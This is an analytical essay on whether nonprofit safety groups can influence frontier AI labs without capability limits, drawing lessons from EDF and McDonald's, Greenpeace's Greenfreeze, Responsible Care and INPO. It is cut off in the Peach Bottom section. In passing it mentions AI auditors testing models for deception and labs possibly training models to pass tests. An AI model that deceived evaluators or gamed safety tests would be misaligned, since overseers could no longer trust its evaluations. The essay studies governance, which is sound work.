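# Can safety organizations steer frontier AI labs without capability restrictions?

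## The claim and how it can be tested

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, that trains the most capable AI models. The most capable models keep changing, so any definition needs a cut-off. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes systems that are no more than a year behind the best.

A safety organization is a body outside the labs that works to reduce harm from AI and has no legal power over the labs. Most are nonprofits or research groups. The term also covers government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, that can test a model but cannot block it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a typical nonprofit. Its staff measure what AI agents, meaning models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, can do and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. METR is funded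 mostly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from them.

The line between lab insiders and outsiders is blurry. *Let's have more partial insiders*, a 2026 blog post, describes people who are not employees of a lab but have some of what employees have, such as access to a model's internals or training data.

The claim is that safety organizations can make frontier labs behave more safely by working with them, without asking anyone to limit how capable the models become.

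### From access to lower risk

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a group expects its work to produce the result it wants. For cooperative work with labs, the chain runs roughly like this:

1. The group gains access to a lab, or the trust of people who work there.
2. It supplies something the lab can use: a test, a software tool, a draft policy.
3. One lab adopts it.
4. Other labs copy the first one.
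5. Labs catch more dangers, or guard against them better, and the risk falls.

An attempt to steer a lab can fail at any step. A lab can welcome a safety organization's involvement for years without using any of its work. It can also adopt a test, find that its model fails, and release the model anyway.

Few groups write down how they expect their work to make AI safer. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive and dangerous behavior, did so in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, which is unusually frank about the weak points. Apollo expects outside testers to find some dangerous models before release, labs to take more care when they know an audit is coming, and policymakers to take the problem more seriously after a convincing demonstration. But Apollo says all this assumes that regulations will require independent audits, and will require action when an audit finds something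 bad. Until regulations do both, auditors can only advise, and the lab decides. Apollo wants audit findings to be able to stop a release, with a regulator's backing. That is a limit on releasing models, so the best-documented version of the cooperative strategy relies, in the long run, on the kind of rule that the strategy is supposed to do without.

Labs also have theories of change, and Anthropic (2026) described its own when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP is a frontier safety policy, meaning a lab's published rules tying model capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic had hoped that the rules would force its own staff to build safeguards on time, and that rivals would then compete to match them in a "race to the top". After two and a half years, it judged that both had happened to some degree. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months,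 and California, New York and the EU later began to require published frameworks of this sort. Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the event would persuade other companies and governments to act. By its own account, this mostly failed, partly because the tests were too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic is assessing its own policy here, but the failure it admits is important because it means the policies spread without agreement about the danger.

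### Partnerships, tools and norms

Outside groups can influence labs mainly through partnerships, tooling and norms. In a partnership, a group works with a lab by agreement. For example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. Tooling means making something that labs can run themselves, such as Inspect, the free software for testing models that the UK's AI Security Institute publishes. A norm is a shared expectation of what a responsible lab does, such as publishing a frontier safety policy. Twelve companies had published one by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

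A partnership lasts only as long as the lab consents to it, while a lab can adopt a free tool without speaking to its makers. Norms spread furthest, reaching companies the safety organization has never dealt with, but they are also the hardest to trace to a source.

### Where a capability restriction begins

A capability restriction is a limit on training, scaling or releasing more capable models, set by a law, a treaty or a lab's own binding pledge. Tests, risk reports, security work and filters on a model's answers are not capability restrictions, even when they are expensive. *Theory of Change*, by the campaign group PauseAI, calls for a worldwide halt to frontier development until developers can do it safely and under democratic control. It describes two routes to a halt, an international treaty or a stoppage in the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for training,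 TSMC makes them, and ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs.

A lab's promise to pause under stated conditions is an awkward case. From September 2023, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe how the exceptions to this promise widened. The first version let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency". The second, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. It has since revised the policy four more times, and the July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

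The promise to pause was a capability restriction on paper while it stood, but in practice no outsider could enforce it, and the company that made it also wrote its escape clause. It is sensible to count the promise to pause in such a policy as a restriction, but not the promises to test, report and add safeguards. If the promise to pause made a lab take its safeguards seriously, then the policy is poor evidence that outsiders can succeed without restrictions.

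### The case for working with the labs

The labs have most of the relevant information. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments rely on public documents and public products, which rarely show the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Checking this requires access inside the labs, so a group that refuses all contact with them can argue only from what they choose to publish.

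A global treaty on AI also faces political opposition. On November 19, 2026, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI has "some bad elements" needing careful management, but that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). China's president called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). American voters may not share Trump's position, and PauseAI maintains that most people would like AI to slow down. But a global treaty seems unlikely to work without the United States, which is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so a group that wants results this year has a reason to try to steer the labs instead.

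The third argument is that labs can adopt some safety measures without sacrificing much. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run a large philanthropic funder and now works at Anthropic, made this case in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2025, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. His model is farm animal welfare, where campaigners funded by his old organization stopped holding out for bans and asked grocers and fast food chains to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. The companies agreed quickly, and Karnofsky put adherence at around 50%, maybe more. He thinks there is a long list of similar measures for AI that a lab can adopt without losing the race. Anthropic's experience offers some support. It built filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and says it managed this whole tier of safeguards "at reasonable costs".

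Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, so he is not a neutral witness. He also says the companies in his egg example signed because of protests and bad publicity. That supports asking companies for changes they can easily make, but it is much weaker support for being friendly to them. He concedes that he sees no way to reduce the risk from AI to a low level unless government policy plays an important part.

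A 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten asked why AI safety people did not treat the labs as environmentalists treat oil companies. It argued that shaming works best on companies capable of shame, so a hostile campaign would slow the most careful labs and give careless ones the lead. The safety side would also lose its access to models and its standing with AI researchers. The essay's example of a careless company was Facebook, whose parent, Meta, has since joined METR's pilot, so the ranking of careful and careless labs is less fixed than the argument requires.

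### The case against

Labs decide which outside assessors get access. When they share non-public information with assessors, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and Brundage and colleagues note that the labs can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. An assessor that hopes to be invited back therefore has a reason to be lenient. Apollo Research, itself an auditor, worries that auditors may start to flatter the leading labs because they have only a handful of them as customers. METR refuses payment from labs, which removes part of the problem, but it still depends on them for access.

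The bad outcome is co-option, in which a group comes to serve the company it set out to change because it depends on the company for access, money, jobs or goodwill. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) describes the same process from the company's side, where an institution adopts parts of its critics' message, and often wins their support, without acting on their demands or giving them any power to decide. A closely related problem is safety-washing, which means presenting work or products as making AI safer when they do little or nothing to that end. A lab can use an evaluator's report this way even if the evaluator was honest and did nothing wrong.

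Competition is the next problem. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an Anthropic executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. PauseAI, one of the labs' harshest critics, says much the same about race dynamics. Karnofsky's explanation is instead that many of the people racing do not want to slow down. Under either explanation, an outside group that wins over one lab does not bind the others, and their progress puts pressure on the lab it won over.

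Finally, helping labs takes time that could be spent working to pass laws. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that evaluations depend on regulations that do not exist and crowd out the effort to pass them. The size of this effect is unclear because nobody knows how many evaluators would otherwise be lobbying. The voluntary frameworks also contributed to the laws in California, New York and the EU, but as Anthropic describes them, those laws require labs to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which falls short of limiting what labs may build.

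### Why adoption does not prove influence

In a hypothetical case, a small nonprofit writes a test for whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent. By the end of the year, four labs are using the test, and the nonprofit tells its donors that it has changed the industry.

In this example, Lab A was two months from finishing a similar test that a big customer had requested. Labs B and C already ran their own tests and switched because the nonprofit's was free. Lab D had no test planned and adopted this one only because the nonprofit asked. Its next model failed, and Lab D released it unchanged. The nonprofit therefore got Lab A a test two months sooner, saved Labs B and C some engineering time, and prompted one new test, at Lab D, that changed no decision. Four labs adopted the test that year, but quite possibly no model was safer when released.

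The nonprofit can also underestimate its influence. Suppose Lab E turned the test down, then worried about getting a bad score from someone else and spent three weeks fixing its model before release. The nonprofit would count this as a failure, even though prompting those fixes may have been its most valuable work that year.

The nonprofit should want to know its counterfactual influence, the part of a change that would not have happened without it. Real data rarely show this directly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on eight promises that the White House obtained in 2023. The high scorers tended to be early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The scores don't show whether signing early and joining the forum made companies behave better, or whether companies that already meant to behave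 well were the first to sign and join.

Credit for the twelve safety policies is also hard to assign. METR says it prototyped the approach of scaling safeguards to measured capabilities, and that many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea. Anthropic says its own policy encouraged the others. Both claims may be true, and we can't tell from the number of policies how much each organization contributed.

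### Four questions for each case

To judge a real case, it helps to ask:

1. Did the lab do something costly that it had not planned?
2. Would it have done so anyway?
3. Did the change last when it hurt the business?
4. Did it reduce the harm, or only improve appearances?

To adopt a safety measure, a lab may have to spend money, delay a release, lose customers or disclose something embarrassing. Asking whether it did is a little unfair to Karnofsky's strategy, which looks for measures that require almost no sacrifice. Such measures may do a lot of good, but they are weak evidence that anyone outside influenced the lab, since a lab might well adopt an easy and useful idea by itself.

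It is seldom possible to be certain whether the lab would have acted anyway. The useful evidence is what the lab had planned before the safety organization got involved, what similar labs did without any such contact, and testimony from people with no stake in the answer. Often this evidence supports only a rough probability.

The commitments in Anthropic's policy have had mixed durability so far. The safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, which the company found manageable, are still in place. Anthropic withdrew the pause pledge after 29 months, before its models reached the levels at which keeping it would have been most burdensome.

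Harm is the hardest to judge because the disasters that these groups worry about most have not happened. Apollo Research points out that current tests can at best prove that a dangerous capability is present, not that it is absent, and that labs may end up training their models to pass. A clean score is therefore weak evidence of safety. It is better to look for a lab decision that outsiders changed, such as a release that the lab held back or a flaw that it fixed because an outsider found it.

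## Environmental groups as partners: McDonald's packaging and Greenpeace's refrigerator

Environmental groups tried to steer companies by working with them decades before anyone tried it with AI labs, and two of their attempts are well documented. In 1990 the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American group of lawyers, scientists and economists, joined McDonald's in a task force on waste. Two years later Greenpeace, famous for protesting against companies, paid one in East Germany to build a refrigerator. Neither group asked anyone to sell fewer hamburgers or refrigerators. But McDonald's was also facing a boycott, and an international treaty was already forcing the refrigerator industry to change, so it takes work to separate the effects of the partnerships from those of the other pressures.

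### The foam box

McDonald's originally served its burgers in paper and cardboard. In the 1970s, when the public was worried about trees being cut down, it paid the Stanford Research Institute to compare packaging materials. The institute preferred polystyrene foam, which took less energy to make and was easier to recycle than coated paperboard, according to a University of Michigan case study from WDI Publishing. McDonald's began switching to foam in 1976. By 1990 its customers were throwing away more than 45 million pounds of polystyrene a year, Time's *One Big Mac, Hold the Box* reported. The hinged foam burger box, or clamshell, had by then become a symbol of waste.

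Activists in Vermont began picketing McDonald's on August 1, 1987. The Citizens Clearinghouse for Hazardous Waste, which worked with local anti-pollution groups, then coordinated a national campaign called McToxics. *McLibel Trial Testimony on Polystyrene* (Lipsett, 1994) gives the Clearinghouse's side of the story, as told by a witness in a libel case. Supporters mailed used boxes to the company's headquarters, and a New Jersey high school student demonstrated outside the United Nations as "Ronald McToxic". Berkeley, Portland and Suffolk County in New York banned foam packaging. At a meeting in 1989, Shelby Yastrow, McDonald's senior vice president for environmental affairs, handed the campaigners a list of about five pages, naming places that had banned foam or were considering it. Yastrow told Time that McDonald's could go back to paper, but "we see no reason to change".

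### The task force

EDF had contacted McDonald's in 1989, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mac Attack on Solid Waste*, and the task force started work in August 1990. Both sides were wary. Under the terms described in the Los Angeles Times' *McDonald's to Do Away With Foam Packages*, McDonald's paid EDF nothing and could not use its name for promotion. In return, McDonald's did not have to follow any advice it disagreed with. The two sides had not even agreed to publish a joint report.

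McDonald's and EDF had their first real argument over the foam clamshell box. McDonald's was already recycling foam from about 1,000 restaurants, and in October 1990 it told EDF it planned to expand the program to all of them. EDF's head, Fred Krupp, replied that he would publicly refuse to endorse it. Over several days of calls and meetings, EDF's staff argued that paper wraps would work just as well in the kitchens and take up 90% less space. Recycling in the restaurants would also miss the 60% of packages that customers took with them. At the start of November, McDonald's announced that it would drop the foam boxes.

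The full waste plan followed in 1991, with 42 initiatives, pilot projects and tests. CBSM's *McDonald's Waste Reduction Task Force* lists reusable shipping containers, durable pallets, washable coffee filters, and pump dispensers in place of condiment packets among them. A senior officer reported progress to the board. Much of this was invisible to customers because most of the company's waste arose behind the counter. The Environmental Defense Fund's *McDonald's saves billions cutting waste* puts the share at nearly 80%.

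Ten years later, the Environmental Defense Fund reported that McDonald's had eliminated 150,000 tons of packaging, recycled more than a million tons of cardboard and cut restaurant waste by 30%. These are the partners' own figures, and they vary. CBSM, for example, gives two million tons of cardboard. Before the changes, McDonald's restaurants in the United States sent 2 million pounds of garbage a day to landfills and incinerators, according to the Roanoke Times. At that rate, they would have sent about 3.65 million tons over ten years. The packaging savings equal roughly 4% of that, and a million tons of cardboard equals roughly 27%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from recycling shipping boxes, which were not a subject of the protests.

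### Boycott or partnership?

The New York Times credited EDF with persuading McDonald's to give up foam. *McDonalds Caves In to Pressure from Kids* (Montague, 1990), in a newsletter for grassroots activists, called this "entirely misinformed" and said McDonald's brought EDF in "only at the bitter end when the jig was up". Montague and Lipsett were on the campaigners' side, but people with no reason to flatter the campaigners gave similar accounts. *McDonald's Corporation* (Lattin and Lubetkin, 1991), a Stanford business-school case, describes a company under pressure from its customers and its own franchises. When Ed Rensi, the president of McDonald's US operations, announced the switch, he said that some studies found foam environmentally sound, but "our customers just don't feel good about it". Meadows, an environmental scientist and newspaper columnist, thought the local bans had done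 more than anything else to get industry's attention.

The best evidence that the boycott mattered comes from abroad. Lipsett testified that McDonald's was still using foam in Bavaria in 1991, and he thought this was because campaigners there had never put the company under the same pressure. EDF's argument about bulk applied equally there, so if it had been enough by itself, McDonald's should have dropped the boxes there too. The former organizers of McToxics could not report until 2018 that the company was eliminating foam everywhere.

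So McDonald's would probably have given up the clamshell in the United States eventually. Burger King and Wendy's had already stopped wrapping their sandwiches in foam. EDF kept McDonald's from trying foam recycling first. There is unusually good evidence of what McDonald's would otherwise have done, because it told EDF that it planned to keep foam and spend money on recycling it. EDF probably had more influence on the rest of the waste program, since no one was boycotting McDonald's over items such as coffee filters. But McDonald's had already made some of these changes itself, switching to recycled napkins and redesigning the boxes in which it shipped its french fries.

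McDonald's gave up little. It had to abandon a recycling program it had publicly defended, and one trade magazine accused it of "flip-flopping", according to GlobaLens' *McDonald's (B2)* (1995). But EDF now advertises that the partnership saved the company billions. The changes lasted in the United States, though nobody knows whether they would have lasted if they had been expensive. The wraps took up less landfill space, but paper was not obviously better overall. The research institute had thought paper was worse, and EDF itself called the new wrap an "interim step".

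### A refrigerator that runs on camping gas

In a refrigerator, a liquid evaporates in pipes inside the cabinet and absorbs heat from the food. A compressor then squeezes the vapor, which turns back into liquid in pipes on the outside and releases the heat into the kitchen. Many fluids can do this if they boil at the right temperature.

For decades the usual refrigerant was R-12, one of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which do not burn but destroy the ozone layer. A mixture of propane and isobutane boils at almost the same temperature, about −30°C, and refrigerator makers had used such hydrocarbons in the 1930s. The mixture is flammable, but a household refrigerator needs only a little, and the gas stays in a sealed circuit. Greenpeace's *Greenfreeze* (1993) proposed a design that used no more than 20 grams.

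In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFCs. The chemical industry's favored replacement for refrigerators was R-134a, a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC). HFCs don't deplete the ozone layer, but R-134a warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Greenpeace wanted neither CFCs nor R-134a. Two scientists in Dortmund had tested an old hydrocarbon mixture in their own laboratory refrigerators, and Greenpeace offered the technology to every West German manufacturer, but all of them refused.

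Wölfel, in *Eine ökologische Innovation aus dem Erzgebirge*, used company archives to reconstruct the manufacturers' response. They objected that the gas could burn, but they also didn't want to write off R-134a, which had taken about five years and about 100 million marks to develop. Hartman and Stafford (2006), in *Chilling with Greenpeace, From the Inside Out*, give another reason: the appliance makers bought their compressors from suppliers, and the available ones would not work with the mixture. Wölfel's account suggests this problem was more commercial than technical. The compressor design did not have to change, but suppliers who had just introduced a line for R-134a saw no point in adding another. Some of the industry's suppliers also held patents on the new chemicals, according to The Open University's *Working with our environment*.

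Greenpeace's partner was DKK Scharfenstein, a former state company in Saxony that was soon renamed Foron. It had lost 70 million marks on sales of 71 million in 1991, and the Treuhand, the agency that privatized or closed East Germany's state companies, was about to liquidate it. Foron still made its own compressors. Because of East German shortages, it also still insulated its refrigerators with polystyrene, an outdated material that contained no CFCs or HFCs. Polystyrene, the problem in the McDonald's case, was therefore an environmental advantage here. In July 1992 Greenpeace paid 26,000 marks (about $17,000) for ten prototypes.

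The Treuhand ordered Foron to cancel the press conference. Foron's managing director threatened to tell the reporters why it had been cancelled and to resign in front of them. The official in charge flew in by helicopter and, after several hours of talks, promised his support. Greenpeace then spent 100,000 marks promoting the refrigerator, and within four weeks had about 65,000 orders for a product that did not yet exist. The mail-order company Neckermann ordered 20,000. The Treuhand provided five million marks to get the design ready for production.

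Seven leading brands sent dealers across Germany a leaflet warning that Greenpeace's refrigerator might explode. Months later, at a trade fair in February 1993, Bosch-Siemens and Liebherr showed hydrocarbon refrigerators of their own. By 1994 most German manufacturers had switched to hydrocarbons.

### How the design spread, and why America waited

Foron had invented neither the gas mixture nor the insulation, so it had no patent and anyone could copy the design, much as any lab can now use free software for testing AI models. This suited Greenpeace, which wanted as many hydrocarbon refrigerators as possible, but Foron needed to be the only company selling them. Larger companies overtook Foron, it went bankrupt, and its factory closed for good in 2002.

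Hartman and Stafford report that Greenpeace counted nearly 150 million Greenfreeze refrigerators by 2004, from the largest manufacturers in Western Europe, China, Japan and India. The US Environmental Protection Agency cited a UN panel's 2010 estimate that a third of the roughly 100 million household refrigerators and freezers made each year used hydrocarbons. The Renewable Energy Institute's *Nexus of Survival* gives the highest total, more than 650 million units.

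American companies could not sell Greenfreeze-style refrigerators for household use until February 2012, when the EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2011) took effect. US law requires companies to notify the EPA and submit their safety data before marketing a substitute for an ozone-depleting chemical. The EPA allowed up to 57 grams of gas in each cooling circuit, nearly three times what the original Greenfreeze needed, so the amount of gas was hardly the obstacle. The EPA (2011) said it acted after requests from General Electric, Ben and Jerry's and two smaller companies.

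It is less clear why no big manufacturer had pushed this through in the 1990s. Caution about flammable gases must explain part of the delay. Another likely reason is that American manufacturers already had a legal substitute in R-134a and, with hydrocarbons off the market, had no domestic competitor like Foron to embarrass them. Unilever, which owned Ben and Jerry's, had been converting its ice cream freezers elsewhere with Greenpeace's encouragement, so the campaign may have contributed even to the American approval.

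### The treaty's share

The Montreal Protocol deserves most of the credit for getting CFCs out of refrigerators, and German manufacturers would have given them up even without Greenpeace. Foron's engineers had been looking for a replacement since 1987 because they feared losing their export markets under the protocol. A German law banning CFCs came into force in 1991, and the West German manufacturers had promised to stop using them from 1994.

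The German manufacturers had promised to switch to R-134a, however, and Greenpeace changed that. The United States shows what could have happened otherwise. Under the same treaty, American manufacturers replaced CFCs with HFCs, and hydrocarbons were not approved for household refrigerators until almost two decades after Foron's first sales. The comparison is imperfect because American safety rules were different too, but most cases don't offer one this good. The German companies had also invested heavily in R-134a, which makes their reversal much better evidence of outside influence than McDonald's switch to paper wraps.

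The change also didn't depend on goodwill to last. Hydrocarbons were cheap and easy to buy, while R-134a was expensive, and Foron's engineers cut their design's energy use by about 10% within months. A company that had converted its factory had no reason to convert it back. Each refrigerator holds only a few grams of gas, but keeping a potent greenhouse gas out of hundreds of millions of them meaningfully reduces harm.

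Still, Greenpeace could choose the replacement only because governments had already banned the original. Without the ban, manufacturers would have had no reason to change a cooling circuit that worked. The AI disclosure laws in California, New York and the EU set no comparable deadline that outside groups could use.

### What protest does for the partner in the room

McDonald's wanted EDF's endorsement because children were picketing its restaurants. Yastrow said as much to the Los Angeles Times, explaining that EDF's staff could tell the company how environmentalists would see its decision. Krupp's threat to withhold the endorsement therefore worked. EDF was also free to walk away because it was taking no money from the company.

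The Clearinghouse had learned how quickly a group can lose this kind of power. In 1989, by Lipsett's account, McDonald's agreed to start recycling foam and to fly local activists to its headquarters for a meeting. In exchange, the Clearinghouse promised not to picket the opening of the company's 10,000th restaurant. The restaurant opened without a picket, and McDonald's then refused to meet the activists.

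Greenpeace's dealings with Coca-Cola come closest to an experiment, because Greenpeace made much the same request of the company first by offering to collaborate and then by protesting. Greenpeace had helped write the environmental guidelines for the 2000 Sydney Olympics, which called for refrigeration free of HFCs. Coca-Cola was a sponsor, but only 100 of its 1,800 units at the site were HFC-free. In January 2000 Greenpeace's Australian chief executive wrote to Coca-Cola's top executive offering to collaborate, and the company replied that its use of HFCs complied with the Montreal Protocol. Greenpeace then made posters of distressed polar bears with Coca-Cola's lettering and toured Australia with a giant vending machine that dispensed activists dressed as Coke cans. In June the company promised to stop buying new HFC equipment by 2004 wherever affordable alternatives existed. The victory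 was partial, because Coca-Cola kept using HFCs in Sydney, but by 2004 all its major vending machine suppliers were phasing them out. Hartman and Stafford call this mixture of cooperation and protest an "inside-out" strategy. When guests at the World Economic Forum complained to Greenpeace's director about the protesters outside, he replied that he would not be there without them.

Working with a company carried its own risks. Some of Greenpeace's campaigners saw the Foron deal as selling out, and their worry had some basis. Greenpeace had met Foron's technicians ten or twelve times without visiting the production line. When it finally did, at the height of the campaign, it found serious pollution at the plant it was advertising.

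EDF had already seen how companies use such deals. In 1987 it joined a press conference at which foam packagers announced a switch from CFCs to HCFC-22, a related chemical that also damages the ozone layer, though less. The environmental groups had refused to let the packagers describe HCFC-22 as "not a CFC", but McDonald's still printed "CFC-free" on its placemats.

The 1990 agreement kept EDF's name out of McDonald's promotions, but the company still benefited. By 1993, according to WDI Publishing, the partnership had helped persuade the public that McDonald's was an environmental leader. That spring another group, the Beyond Beef Coalition, began a campaign to reduce beef consumption. Unlike the packaging issue, this threatened the company's main product, and the chief executive worried that the campaign would damage the reputation McDonald's had built with EDF.

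## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear industries

EDF and Greenpeace each dealt with one company at a time, but a norm can reach a whole industry. Two American industries tried to create one after a disaster. Electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. The chemical industry started Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industries set up both schemes themselves, so the schemes provide little evidence about how outsiders persuade a company. They provide better evidence about what happens to a shared standard once it exists, with and without enforcement.

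### A pledge without penalties

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, required its members to join a self-regulation program called Responsible Care. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the program had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, which set procedures but did not require specific results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had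 never expelled a company for failing to comply.

King and Lenox tested the program on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, using the emissions that plants had to report to the EPA from 1987 to 1996. They counted 246 chemicals and weighted each by its toxicity, using one divided by the number of pounds whose accidental release triggers emergency action. This threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated each plant's expected emissions for each year from its number of employees and its branch of the industry. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions, and a company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

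Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the program began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in the rate of improvement was 0.045 a year, which is small compared with the standard deviation of companies' annual changes, about 0.4. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, though that stricter test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The results therefore support the conclusion that membership didn't help more strongly than the conclusion that it did harm.

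Non-members' environmental performance began improving faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about their old pace. The association could still truthfully have said that pollution had dropped sharply since it launched the program, because the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade.

### Joining for the label

Outsiders could not easily tell which chemical companies polluted most, and membership made a bad company look like the others. After an accident, a member could also argue in court that it had followed accepted practice. The dirtiest companies had the most to gain from this protection. If nobody screens applicants, a label attracts those who least deserve it, which economists call adverse selection. King and Lenox also warn of moral hazard, where a company stops making an effort once it has the label.

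A more charitable explanation is that dirty companies joined because they had the most to learn from their peers. Members may also have seemed dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully than non-members.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 to try to separate the effect of the program from the kind of company that joined it. They used factors that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect emissions at the plant being studied, such as the situation of the company's other plants. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey, which might push Dow into the program without changing anything at a Dow plant in Louisiana. By this method, they found that membership raised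 a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the program. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of normal reductions.

The method assumes that Dow would not take what it learned in New Jersey and use it in Louisiana. This is a strong assumption, and the 15.9% figure is probably less reliable than it looks. But neither team found any sign that membership reduced pollution.

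The evidence on accidents is more favorable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 per 100 plants. The true effect could be anywhere in that range, but both estimates favor the program. The results for accidents probably differ because an explosion hurts the company that has it, while routine emissions mostly hurt other people. Companies would have wanted good advice on preventing explosions even if nobody was checking.

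### Adding outside auditors

King and Lenox had no power over the chemical industry, but their research seems to have changed the program. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King recalls that the industry resisted at first, then replaced the program's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a way to discipline members. This account comes from one of the researchers, but it cites a federal report that also gave the research a direct role. The research was possible because the law required chemical plants to report their emissions. King and Lenox thought a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many other industries.

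The association made certification compulsory from 2005. Every three years, auditors visited a company's headquarters and some of its plants. The company had to have a management system and show progress, but the standard set no level of emissions (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions (2019, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. These results can't exclude a small benefit. King was more hopeful, citing evidence that members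 had become more likely to run management systems that reduced toxic waste, but that work came out in 2005, before the audits could have had much effect.

A label can also decline because its owner relaxes the rules. Fair Trade coffee was originally a label for cooperatives of small farmers. Under pressure from campaigners, Starbucks began selling some in the United States in 2000, and other large buyers followed. At the end of 2011 the American certifier, Fair Trade USA, left the international Fairtrade system and opened its coffee label to large plantations, which the international rules excluded. Fair Trade USA argued, reasonably, that hired plantation workers deserved the benefits too. But it also earned fees on certified sales, and big companies could buy more certified coffee if plantations were allowed to supply it. The timing doesn't prove that the large buyers caused the change,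 but the case shows how a certifier's income can come to depend on the companies whose conduct it certifies.

### Inspections by rival utilities

INPO's membership is voluntary too, but INPO inspects its members much more closely. It sends a team that includes people from other utilities to watch a nuclear plant's staff at work. Afterwards the team meets the utility's chief executive, and INPO gives the plant a confidential rating. In the 1980s the worst rating was a 5. Plants with poor ratings got extra visits.

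The ratings are not public, but they can reach a utility's insurers. By 1984 one insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, required the Philadelphia Electric Company to have INPO send it every evaluation report. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers still use INPO's standards as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. US law also requires every reactor operator to contribute if the cost of a major accident anywhere exceeds the private coverage, as Reddy explains in a blog post on insurance. These pressures are backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can fine a utility or close its plant.

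*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the best-known study of INPO, judged it a success. The title refers to the utilities' situation after Three Mile Island, when another accident at any one plant might have ruined them all. Camacho notes that the United States has had no nuclear accident since. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

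The evidence is still weaker than it is for chemicals, because every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, which leaves no non-members to compare, and because the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The system also missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio until workers discovered in 2002 that it had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel. The previous fall, NRC inspectors had prepared an order to shut the plant, but senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*.

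### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant shows how much INPO could achieve by itself. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a confidential letter to a member of the company's board. One of the company's senior executives forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

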